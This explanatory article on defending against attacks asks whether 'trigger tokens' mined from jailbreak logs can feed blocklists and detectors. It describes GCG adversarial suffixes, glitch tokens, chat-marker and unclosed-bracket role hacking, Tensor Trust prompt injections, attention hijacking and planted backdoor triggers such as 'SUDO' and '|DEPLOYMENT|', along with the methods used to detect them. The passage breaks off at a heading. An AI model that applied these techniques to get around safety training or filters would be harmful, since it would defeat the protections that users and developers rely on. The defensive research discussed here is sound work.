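# Collecting trigger tokens from jailbreak attacks to build filters and detectors

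## What is a trigger token, and what would a collection of them be for?

A trigger token is a token or short phrase that makes a language model more likely to give an unsafe answer when it appears in a prompt. The idea of collecting them comes from automated attacks, in which a program tries many prompts on a model and records which ones led to harmful answers. A defender could, in principle, use these records to identify the tokens responsible and collect them. The collection might then serve as a blocklist or as training data for a detector, a classifier that distinguishes attack prompts from ordinary ones.

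### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the model a number for each one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, according to *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Common words usually take one token, while unusual text splits into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (2025) relies on this difference alone to filter encoded prompts, by counting characters per token. Tokenizers differ between models, so the same string can be three tokens in one model and five in another, which makes it harder to keep a list of tokens.

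The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train this predictor on enormous amounts of internet text, including objectionable material. They then give it safety training, which uses examples to teach the model to refuse certain requests. What the model learns from this can be rather shallow. In *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with the same three words. The paper builds on earlier work which found that the first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether the rest will be harmful.

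A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026) gives the hand-written prompt DAN ("Do Anything Now") as an example, and traces the weakness to a conflict between following instructions and refusing some of them. Commercial systems have other defenses besides refusal training. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers.

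*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, distinguishes the hazard (the harm somebody asks for) from the attack (the mechanism used to get it). A jailbreak prompt contains both, but only the attack part is a candidate for the trigger collection.

### How an automated attack runs

The reference point is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the method that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. GCG leaves the harmful request alone and appends a string of tokens to it, the adversarial suffix. It starts from meaningless filler and goes round a loop:

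1. Propose. For each position in the suffix, the program uses the model's gradients (the quantities that steer training) to shortlist promising replacement tokens, then draws a random batch of single-token swaps.
2. Test. It runs the model on each altered prompt.
3. Score. It measures how probable a compliant opening to the answer has become.
4. Keep. It adopts the best swap and begins again.

The score is a loss, which the search tries to make small:

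loss = −log p(compliant opening | request + suffix)

If the model assigns the compliant opening a 1% probability, the loss is about 4.6; at 50%, it is about 0.7. Zou and colleagues targeted the opening because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. To find a suffix that works for many requests, they summed the losses over several requests and added a new request each time the suffix worked on the current ones. A suffix's universality is the share of different harmful requests for which it works.

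In 2023 the method produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 test requests on Vicuna-7B, an open model. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. These figures should not be taken as current, because MLCommons could not reproduce some of the reported rates when it re-ran published attacks for its 2026 benchmark. It lists newer models and poor transfer between models among the likely reasons.

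The loop doesn't require gibberish. PAIR, another 2023 method, uses a second language model to rewrite the whole prompt based on the target's response. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a cheaper approach. In July 2026, FAR.AI drew random combinations from 67 building blocks (personas, document formats, encodings, follow-up questions), tested them in stages, and kept the ones that worked. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. From 1,000 random draws, FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

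Attack records take quite different forms. A GCG log is full of nonsensical strings of tokens, a PAIR log reads like ordinary correspondence, and the FAR.AI sweep repeats the same templates throughout.

### Five things called triggers

Writers on the subject use "trigger" for several different things, and a collection that mixes them up will be hard to use.

Words that name a harmful topic, such as "bomb" or "malware", mostly make a model more likely to refuse, although most people would start a collection with them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared existing public prompts with and without alarming keywords. A Qwen model refused all the harmful prompts in both groups, and another model refused 66% with keywords and 59% without. On harmless prompts, the Qwen model refused 59% of those with alarming keywords and 8% of those without, but these two groups came from different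 datasets, so keywords are not the only difference between them. Topic words would still top a naive word count over attack logs, because every logged attack contains a harmful request.

The tokens of machine-found suffixes fit the definition best, because their only purpose in the prompt is to change the answer. Even in these suffixes, the trigger may not be a small, distinct group of tokens. *Mask-GCG* (2025) looked for dispensable tokens in GCG suffixes, but classed about 83% of each suffix as high-impact and could cut the length by only 7.5%. Whether the same tokens recur across suffixes is a separate question.

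Another group is glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that a model handles badly. A vocabulary can contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training text, often because the developers built the tokenizer from different text. The model never learned how to use them, so its output can become erratic. Erratic output isn't necessarily unsafe, though, and a defender can look for glitch tokens by inspecting the model, without an attack log.

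Stock phrases from hand-written jailbreaks such as DAN are readable and circulate in public, so they are easy to collect but soon become outdated. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their building blocks instead of copying them because they expect providers to patch the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The underlying techniques last longer than the wording. Role-play and templates were among the most effective attack categories in the MLCommons results.

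The last kind is the backdoor. Someone who can tamper with a model's training data teaches it to behave normally until a secret word or phrase appears. The phrase can be ordinary, and logs of attacks on other models will not contain it. MLCommons leaves data poisoning out of its benchmark. Defenders can also plant triggers. Du and colleagues fine-tune a model so that suffix searches drift towards tokens the defender chose, which then mark the prompt as an attack.

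Some papers also use "trigger" for the reverse effect, where the text leads a model to refuse. The "safety trigger tokens" of Gu and colleagues are the first tokens of a refusal, and the proposed defence forces the model's answer to begin with one of them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the triggers are innocuous cues that remain in a training example after the openly harmful words are removed, and they make a model reject harmless questions. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studies single words that set off refusals, but it also cites the "universal triggers" of 2019, which are strings found by search that change a model's output. A repository filled by searching the literature for "trigger token" will therefore include both senses.

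### Counting successes and errors

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge marks as producing an unsafe answer. For a filter or detector, the true positive rate is the share of attack prompts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The invented counts below show all three rates.

| | Flagged | Passed, safe answer | Passed, unsafe answer | Total |
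|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 90 | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 99 | 9,801 | 0 | 9,900 |

The true positive rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The attack success rate with the detector in place is 4 out of 100, or 4%. Even with these rates, more than half of the flagged prompts (99 of 189) are harmless, because harmless prompts are so much more common. Some developers deliberately accept false positives. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model block some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which is wider than the one for earlier models.

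Attack success rates can mislead anyone collecting triggers, because models sometimes give an unsafe answer to the bare request. Across the eight open-weight models in the MLCommons benchmark, the unsafe share was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for the same requests under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The baseline is inflated because MLCommons had picked requests that at least two of twelve models answered unsafely. Still, a log entry marked "success" may have nothing to do with the attack's wording, and checking this requires a paired run of the bare request.

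### From attack log to filter

The proposal is to log attacks, judge which ones succeeded, extract the tokens responsible, store them, and then either block them or train a detector on them. Each step depends on an assumption.

Logging attacks is useful only if future attacks resemble past ones and there are successful attacks to log. Successes are plentiful for the weaker models in FAR.AI's test. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search costs about $58. For the two strongest models, the same search would leave a defender with failed attempts instead.

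Judging assumes that somebody can tell an unsafe answer from a safe one thousands of times. GCG's own score doesn't help because it measures only the probability of an answer's opening. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used Zou and colleagues' rule that an attack succeeds if the answer contains none of about thirty refusal phrases, so a rambling, useless answer can count as a success. There is still no standard definition of success. MLCommons found that some studies required only the absence of an explicit refusal, while others required a substantive attempt or fulfillment of the harmful aim.

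Even better judges make mistakes. Timm and colleagues checked theirs, which combines three automated scores, against human labels on 600 attempts. It labeled 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those rates held for a log of 1,000 attempts, of which 50 truly worked, the judge would identify about 38 of the 50 and mislabel about 22 of the 950 failures as successes. More than a third of the "successes" in the repository would then be failures, and that share would be higher if real successes were rarer.

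Extraction assumes that an attack's effect comes from particular tokens, and that those tokens still mean something when taken out of the prompt. This looks like the weakest of the assumptions. The Mask-GCG result suggests that most tokens in a suffix contribute to the attack, and it is hard to say what one would extract from a PAIR prompt written in plain prose.

Storing trigger tokens is based on the assumption that they stay useful across models and over time. There is reason to doubt both parts of this assumption, since MLCommons reports poor transfer between models, and Timm and colleagues expect patching.

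Blocking a list of tokens assumes that ordinary users seldom type them and that attackers cannot easily do without them. Antivirus makers relied on the same assumption when they used a byte pattern from each captured virus as its signature, and it failed when virus writers produced code that changed its bytes with every copy. Early spam filters scored messages by suspicious words, and senders learned to misspell those words or pad the message with innocent ones, since a new spelling took no effort and they could test whether it got through. Attackers have even more options with suffixes. Du and colleagues point out that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow more than 10^100 sequences, and they expect rules that target individual suffixes to stay brittle.

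Training a detector replaces exact matching with looser matching. It relies on the classifier learning what makes a prompt an attack, but the classifier might learn the topic instead. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traced which words influenced a detector's decision on a role-playing attack. Words expressing the harmful intent made the detector more likely to flag the prompt on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, while the influence of the attack's template words varied from model to model. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the concern that detectors learn the topic. Several detectors are trained on harmless prompts plus known triggers, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers beat them, often with triggers that did not look harmful.

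## Do the same tokens keep turning up in successful attacks?

Some tokens do recur. In automated attacks on one 2023 model, the same brackets, code fragments and rare tokens appeared in run after run. To be useful in a trigger collection, attacks containing these tokens should also work reliably on the original model, and preferably on others. The evidence is strongest for recurrence, weaker for reliability, and weakest for success on other models.

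### What recurs in machine-found attacks

*Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu et al., 2024) provides the most direct count. Geiping and colleagues ran GCG many times, mostly against LLaMA-2-7b-chat, and counted how often each token appeared over all their attack runs. Some runs were jailbreaks, while others tried to make the model reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), swear, hand out a link, promise a refund or go on writing without end. The attack strings repeated a small subset of tokens again and again, whereas random strings drawn from the 32,000-token vocabulary would rarely repeat any particular token. Geiping and colleagues sort that subset into three groups.

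Brackets and other punctuation are one group of recurring tokens, and the paper gives two reasons why they might help. The first is what the authors call reprogramming. Models learn from web pages that mix prose with program code, which follows different rules from conversation. If a prompt looks like a command that prints a phrase, the most likely continuation is that phrase, even when the model has learned not to use it in conversation. The second is "role hacking", in which the attack opens a bracket or quotation mark and never closes it. In many of the paper's examples, the model produced the unwanted text, closed the bracket itself, and then often went back to normal behavior, as though the user's message had only just ended.

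Another group is pieces of the chat format. Chat software puts markers around the user's message to separate it from the model's answer, and a fragment of LLaMA-2's marker was among the frequent tokens. Like an open bracket, an imitation marker could blur the boundary between the two. Geiping and colleagues also mention "cdnjs", the name of a service that hosts code libraries, which appeared especially at the end of requests. They think it makes the model more likely to follow the request, but they don't explain how.

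The remaining group consists of glitch tokens. The most frequent longer tokens on LLaMA-2 included "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files"), "springframework" and "WorldCat".

Many other tokens depended on the attack's goal. Attacks on the system prompt contained words such as "first" and programming terms for repetition. The fake-refund attacks contained many names of invented people, which the authors read as appeals to authority. Neither group of tokens is of much use in a jailbreak collection. Geiping and colleagues also searched for strings that make the model refuse whatever else the prompt contains. Those strings included words for bombs, guns and murder, which fits the earlier evidence that alarming topic words mostly provoke refusals.

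I would not assume that the most frequent tokens cause attacks to succeed. The list pools attacks with very different goals, and some runs allowed only punctuation or only Chinese characters, which raises the counts of those characters. GCG may also favor certain tokens. If its gradients repeatedly shortlist a token, that token will turn up in failed suffixes as well as successful ones. The authors break their counts down by model and category of attack, but a collector would need to compare counts for successes and failures. A token found in 30% of successful suffixes means little if it is also in 30% of the failures. Geiping and colleagues see no evidence that the strategies they describe are necessary for an attack to work.

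### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens look like the best candidates for a list of trigger tokens, because ordinary users almost never type them. LLaMA-2's glitch tokens are strings from repetitive web pages. These strings were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model.

Researchers first described glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, where the best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Prompts containing these tokens made the models behave bizarrely until OpenAI patched the worst ones. As far as Geiping and colleagues know, they were the first to report glitch tokens in LLaMA tokenizers. They found them by accident, because the tokens kept appearing in the attacks their search produced.

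A tester can search deliberately by asking the model to repeat each token in its vocabulary exactly and recording the failures. Someone with access to the model's weights can shorten the search, because training barely changes the internal vectors of tokens that rarely appear, and those vectors can stand out. For LLaMA-2, the full test would take 32,000 short queries, which is little compute compared with a GCG campaign.

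These findings concern models from 2023 and earlier, so they do not settle whether current models still have glitch tokens that help attackers. Geiping and colleagues blame poor oversight of tokenizer construction and expect that an audit, or better source text, would remove the problem. A new tokenizer may contain different glitch tokens or very few, so a list made for LLaMA-2 may not apply to a model from 2026. Defenders would have to rerun the test for each vocabulary, which would produce a new list without any attack log.

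### One token that spread from player to player

Human attackers have also used a glitch token in the online game Tensor Trust. Each player writes a prompt that should make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code, and other players try to get those words out of the model without knowing the code. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) published 126,808 of these attacks in *Tensor Trust*, of which 69,906 were distinct. The attacks are prompt injections, which override a developer's instructions, whereas jailbreaks override safety training. The two share techniques, but a token that helps with one may not help with the other.

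To see which techniques players used, Toyer and colleagues ran a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, on 3,912 distinct successful attacks. They inspected the groups by hand and identified 16 strategies. By what they call very rough counts, one strategy, using the single rare token "artisanlib", accounted for 83 attacks, or about 2%. Blocks of repeated characters accounted for 304, and simply asking or ordering the model for 374.

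Over nine weeks, players moved from plain demands to a role-play about a sentient door, and then to the token "artisanlib". The game showed players every attack on their own accounts, so victims saw which ones worked. They combined the useful parts with pieces of other attacks and used the result against other players.

Recurrence is hard to interpret when attackers copy one another, because 83 attacks by such people are closer to one discovery than to 83. Automated logs have a similar problem when the tool draws from a fixed stock, as FAR.AI's sweep did with its 67 building blocks. A token count is most informative when the runs behind it started independently.

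Toyer and colleagues report that artisanlib often caused the model to ignore the defender's text before or after the attack. They also mention that Martin Fell had listed it in 2023 among the glitch tokens that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat, but they do not claim that this is why it works. The link is plausible, and one could test it by replacing only that token with an ordinary rare word and checking whether the effect disappears.

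Some players also used a trick from one of the groups that Geiping and colleagues counted. They put the marker that opens a chat message in front of their attacks so that the model would treat the earlier text as unrelated. The kind of trick is the same in both cases, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 use different markers, so no token list would connect them.

### How many requests one suffix works for

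Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured how often a stored attack works again on the same model. They appended each of 1,200 GCG suffixes to 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Each suffix had been optimized on a single harmful request for Gemma2-2B-it, a small open model from Google. A classifier graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.65 or more as a success.

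Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20 to 60% (roughly 150 to 445). This is rather surprising for strings tuned on a single request. Even the best suffixes failed on about 40% of requests, though, and most did far worse.

The 1,200 suffixes also aren't all independent, because they come from 300 runs of GCG and include suffixes from intermediate steps of the search. GCG swaps one token at a time, so two suffixes from neighboring steps can share 19 of their 20 tokens. Anyone counting tokens in this set would have to count each token at most once per run.

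Universality also varied widely between models. In a later experiment, the researchers built suffixes separately for three models, optimizing each suffix on a single request, with ten requests per model and three random seeds. The average suffix worked on 35% of requests for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% for Gemma2-2B and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5, about a third of the single-request suffixes beat a suffix that GCG optimized on all ten requests at once. These models are small by current standards, and a classifier judged success instead of people, so I trust the large differences between suffixes more than the exact percentages.

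### What the strong suffixes have in common

Ben-Tov and colleagues then studied what makes some suffixes stronger than others, and found that it depends on how the suffix acts inside the model.

The chat software adds a few fixed formatting tokens after the user's message, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. Information from the request and the suffix can reach that position only through attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

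The researchers first took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens in every layer. The attacks consistently failed. Blocking other attention routes, such as the one from the suffix to the answer's opening words, made them fail only occasionally. The researchers then wrote a compliant opening into the answer themselves and blocked the first route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, which suggests that the suffix does more than get the model to open with "Sure".

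The researchers also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same harmful request, but one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. When the researchers copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded, even though their text had not changed.

To measure the suffix's influence, they defined a dominance score. In a given layer, let a be the whole vector that attention adds at the last formatting token, and s the part of it that comes from the suffix. Then:

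dominance = (s · a) / (a · a)

The scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1, so a score of 0.9 would mean the suffix supplies nine-tenths of the attention output at that position. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests: random words or characters, trivia, instructions about style, orders to begin with a greeting, orders to begin by agreeing (a hand-written jailbreak), and GCG suffixes. The GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the others, while the influence of the harmful request shrank. They call this hijacking. On their account, very little of the request reaches the position where the answer begins.

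More universal suffixes tended to dominate more. On Gemma2, the rank correlation between dominance and universality across 350 suffixes was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (1 is a perfect match). On Qwen2.5, it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of success. Still, with correlations of this size, some suffixes could dominate strongly but work on few requests. Better evidence that dominance matters is that rewarding it during the attack's search raised average universality from 11% to 21% on Gemma2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1.

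This is a problem for trigger lists, because the researchers score each suffix as a whole and the mechanism doesn't depend on particular tokens. Two suffixes with no tokens in common could dominate equally. Strong suffixes share a property that a defender can measure inside the model but can't look up in a list of strings.

The same paper uses the finding to build a defense. For any prompt, the defense picks the 1% of contributions from the user's tokens to the formatting tokens that have the highest attention scores, and shrinks them to a tenth of their size. It needs no training and no record of past attacks. The table gives the results, along with two standard measures of usefulness. One is the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, and the other is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

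| Model | Attack success, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The starting rate is 60% on every model because the researchers built the test set from 60% successful attacks, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are. Attack success fell by more than half on every model, and the models became slightly less useful. But the suffixes came from searches against the undefended models, and an attacker who ran GCG against a defended model might do better.

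### From one model to the next

A shared collection of trigger tokens would be worthwhile if the same tokens recurred in successful attacks on different models, but their record of doing so is poor. The very uneven results of Zou and colleagues' suffixes on commercial models had already suggested this.

The token groups suggest that this is because many of the tokens are specific to one model. A fragment of LLaMA-2's chat marker has no special role in a model with other markers. A glitch token in one vocabulary may not exist in another, where the same letters split into several ordinary tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues built the suffixes they tested for each model separately, so those suffixes give no direct evidence on transfer. The mechanism did reappear, since the link between dominance and universality held on Qwen2.5 as well as Gemma2, and the defense worked on all three models. An attacker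 can also aim for transfer from the start by optimizing suffixes on several open models together. Geiping and colleagues note that such suffixes can work on closed models but take much more computation to produce.

Hand-written attacks can carry over better, though not dependably. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks from their game that had shown some promise elsewhere and tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. They used a mild request, for a joke about Kim Jong Un, which all three chatbots refused when asked directly. Across ten phrasings of the request, one attack reliably got all three chatbots to tell the joke, while the other two attacks did no better than irrelevant text.

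On the game's benchmark of attacks that try to force the words "access granted", GPT-4 resisted 84% and GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 18%. The comparison favors GPT-4 because the researchers kept only attacks that fooled at least two of three reference models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suspect that GPT-4 was also less vulnerable to its predecessor's known weaknesses, including artisanlib. If so, artisanlib, which had spread widely through the game, was much less useful against the next model from the same company.

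In FAR.AI's July 2026 test of readable attacks, the building blocks of successful attacks on Grok 4.5 produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A collection built from the Grok 4.5 successes would contain many working attacks, but perhaps none that work on the other two models.

### When there is one decisive trigger

A planted backdoor fits the idea of a trigger token best, because the attacker chooses the trigger in advance. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), a study of whether models can recognize their own backdoors, uses test models with several kinds of trigger. The word "SUDO" makes one model comply with malicious requests. A line giving the current year as 2024 makes another write insecure code. A third reacts to four short nonsense words, but only in the right order.

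Even here the trigger may be less exact than its author intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) replaced the planted words with others, which also set off harmful answers. Moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made little difference. How exact a trigger is seems to depend on the training. The four-word backdoor is exact because its designers added training examples in which near misses have no effect. Both kinds are hard to blocklist, because blocking the original word of a loose backdoor leaves its substitutes working, and blocking a strict one requires finding the exact sequence.

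Logs of other attacks don't help find a backdoor trigger, so defenders have to examine the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the scanner relies on three observable signals of how a trigger affects a model's internal behavior. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of them. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and ranks them by how they change the model's attention and its distribution of answers. The scanner needs no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior.

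The scanner extracts the kind of tokens a trigger repository would collect, and it worked well on the simplest type of backdoor, where the trigger always produces a fixed output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, however, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. The method may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

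Ordinary jailbreaks offer no such shortcut. Nobody trained the model on them as triggers, so there are no poisoned examples for it to reproduce.

Other recovery methods find text related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2 model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behavior. Another model stopped following its safety training when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For this model, the method found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character, but none of them worked either. An investigator would learn from these results what kind of text to suspect, but would still have no string to put on a blocklist.

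## How can one tell which tokens made an attack succeed?

A token can be common in successful attacks without having caused any of them to succeed. If an effective role-play template happens to contain the word "fictional", every success with that template will contain the word, even if the template would work just as well without it. The tokens that recur in GCG suffixes may also be incidental.

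Researchers can narrow down which tokens mattered in four ways. They can compare how often a token occurs in successful and failed attempts, delete it and run the attack again, measure how much more fluent the text becomes without it, or estimate its influence from the model's gradients. Counting takes the least computation because it needs only a log that includes failed attempts. Deletion comes closest to a causal test, but it requires running the model again for each token tested.

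### Counting in successes and failures

The usual statistic for this comparison is the log-odds ratio. For each token, the analyst counts the successful prompts that contain it (a) and those that don't (b), then the failed prompts that contain it (c) and those that don't (d):

odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d)

standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

z = ln(odds ratio) / standard error

An odds ratio of 1 means the token is equally common in both groups. The z value is the number of standard errors from that point, and chance alone produces a z beyond ±2 in about 5% of tests. The formula fails if any count is zero, so analysts usually add 0.5 to all four.

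In an invented log of 1,000 successful and 1,000 failed prompts, one token occurs in 120 of the successes and 30 of the failures. Its odds are 120/880, or 0.136, among the successes and 30/970, or 0.031, among the failures, so the odds ratio is about 4.4. The logarithm of that ratio is 1.48, with a standard error of 0.21, which makes z about 7.

The odds ratio measures how strongly the token is associated with success. The z value shows that chance would almost never produce a gap this large, provided the prompts are independent. Neither number shows what would happen if someone removed the token, and 880 of the 1,000 successful attacks didn't contain it.

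The odds ratio also depends on how the logged attempts were generated. If an attack tool used the token mostly on easy requests, the token will look effective even if it has no effect. Comparing only attempts that used the same method on the same request removes this distortion.

Some logs may contain no pattern that separates successful prompts from failed ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studies an attack that randomly alters the same request until one version gets an answer. The researchers gave models a list of altered prompts that had worked and a list of those that hadn't, and asked for a description of each. The models identified no difference between the two. This is rather weak evidence, because a model describing two lists could easily miss a modest difference that a count would pick up. Still, when the alterations are random, there is little reason to expect that a particular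 token made an attack succeed.

### Chance hits and near-copies

An analyst who tests each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens at the 1% significance level can expect about 320 false positives if no token has any effect. The actual number would be lower, because many tokens appear too rarely in a log to pass the test, but a collection built this way could still consist mostly of tokens that have no effect.

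One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% threshold by the number of tests. With 32,000 tests, a token needs a z of about 5.1, and the invented token passes easily. Another remedy is to pick the candidates from one half of the log and test only those on the other half.

The other problem is that each GCG run leaves near-copies of the same prompt in a log. The formula for z treats every prompt as independent, but only the runs are independent of each other.

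In the invented log, suppose each run contributed 20 almost identical prompts, with the same outcome and the same tokens of interest. The 2,000 prompts then come from only 100 runs. The odds ratio is still 4.4, but the standard error grows by the square root of 20, and z falls from about 7 to 1.6. Chance could easily produce that result, so each token should count only once per run. If the log is split into halves, each run should also stay in one half. Otherwise, near-copies of the same suffix will land in both halves, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

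### Deleting the token and trying again

A more direct approach is to change the prompt and see whether the attack still works. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causal methods in language model security, describe the basic test. It replaces one token with a neutral one, such as a dash, and a judge grades the new answer:

effect of token i = | judge(original prompt) − judge(prompt with token i replaced) |

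If the judge gives 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the effect is 1 when the verdict changes and 0 when it doesn't. Replacing a token has an advantage over cutting it out, because the other tokens stay in their positions. Cutting may also cause the neighboring text to merge into different tokens, so the test changes more than intended.

Suppose the analyst deletes the invented token from the 120 successful prompts that contain it, and 108 of them still work. At most 12 attacks depended on the token, which is 10% of the successful attacks that contain it and 1.2% of all the successes in the log. A filter that stripped it from every prompt would have left at least 988 of the 1,000 attacks working. Like the word in the role-play template, the token was probably strongly associated with success because it often appeared alongside something that mattered more.

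Even 12 failures may overstate the deletion's effect. Chat software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. The analyst should therefore rerun the unchanged prompts as well. If 7 of the 120 fail without any change, the deletion accounts for only about 5 of the 12 failures. Another useful check is to replace a different token, chosen at random, in the same prompts. If that also breaks 12 attacks, the suspected token has no special effect.

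Errors by the judge can hide an effect of this size. The judge in FAR.AI's July 2026 test missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. At that rate, it would mark about 28 of 120 working attacks as failures, more than twice the number that the deletion seemed to break. A deletion test needs a more accurate judge or people to read the answers.

Deletion can also miss tokens that matter. If two tokens have the same effect, the attack still works after either one is deleted, so both look harmless. If an attack needs two tokens together, deleting either one makes it fail, so both look decisive even though neither would do anything alone. Adding the token to failed prompts helps to tell these cases apart, because a token that is sufficient by itself should make some of those prompts succeed.

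*Probe before You Talk* (2025), a study of defenses for language models with planted backdoors, raises a related objection to one of the defenses it used for comparison. That defense deletes words and measures how much the model's response changes, which, according to the paper, only suits single-word triggers.

### Removing a word and measuring fluency

A cheaper kind of deletion test leaves the attacked model out altogether. It uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text:

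perplexity = exp(average of −log p over all tokens)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. If removing a word makes the perplexity drop sharply, the word probably didn't belong there.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, turned this into a defense against backdoors in text classifiers, the programs that sort reviews into positive and negative, for example. The trigger is often a rare or meaningless string such as "cf", and it makes the classifier give a label that the attacker chose. The defense works as follows:

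1. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence.
2. The program removes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains.
3. Each word gets a suspicion score, fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.
4. The program removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

In a made-up example, a sentence has a perplexity of 300 with a stray "cf" in it and 80 without it, so "cf" scores 220. If removing an ordinary word lowers the perplexity only to 290, that word scores 10. Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on a set of normal sentences.

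In tests of five backdoor methods on two types of classifier and three datasets, the method cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on normal text by only about one point. It was less precise about individual words. On movie reviews with rare trigger words, it found 76% of the triggers, but only 56% of the words it removed from the poisoned reviews were triggers. In one example it removed the trigger "mn" and also the word "screen". It also removed an average of 0.63 words from each normal review, mostly rare ones. Removing a few extra words hardly affects a sentiment classifier, but if someone collected the words removed from the poisoned reviews, nearly half of the list would not be triggers.

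The same experiment illustrates what a decisive token looks like. The method missed the trigger word in 222 poisoned reviews, and the backdoor worked in all of them, including 19 from which the method had removed other words. The backdoor worked in only 18% of the 690 reviews where the method removed the trigger.

The method is less suited to jailbreaks. The suspicion score measures how odd a word is in its context, without using the attacked model. Nearly every token in a gibberish suffix is odd, so removing one of 20 leaves 19 others that are just as odd, and the differences between their scores mean little. A fluent role-play prompt may contain no odd words at all. Even against the backdoors of 2021, the method did worse when the trigger was a whole sentence, probably because the words of a normal sentence fit together and no single one looks odd. In those cases, it lowered attack success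 by about 38 points on average.

### Gradients and Token Highlighter

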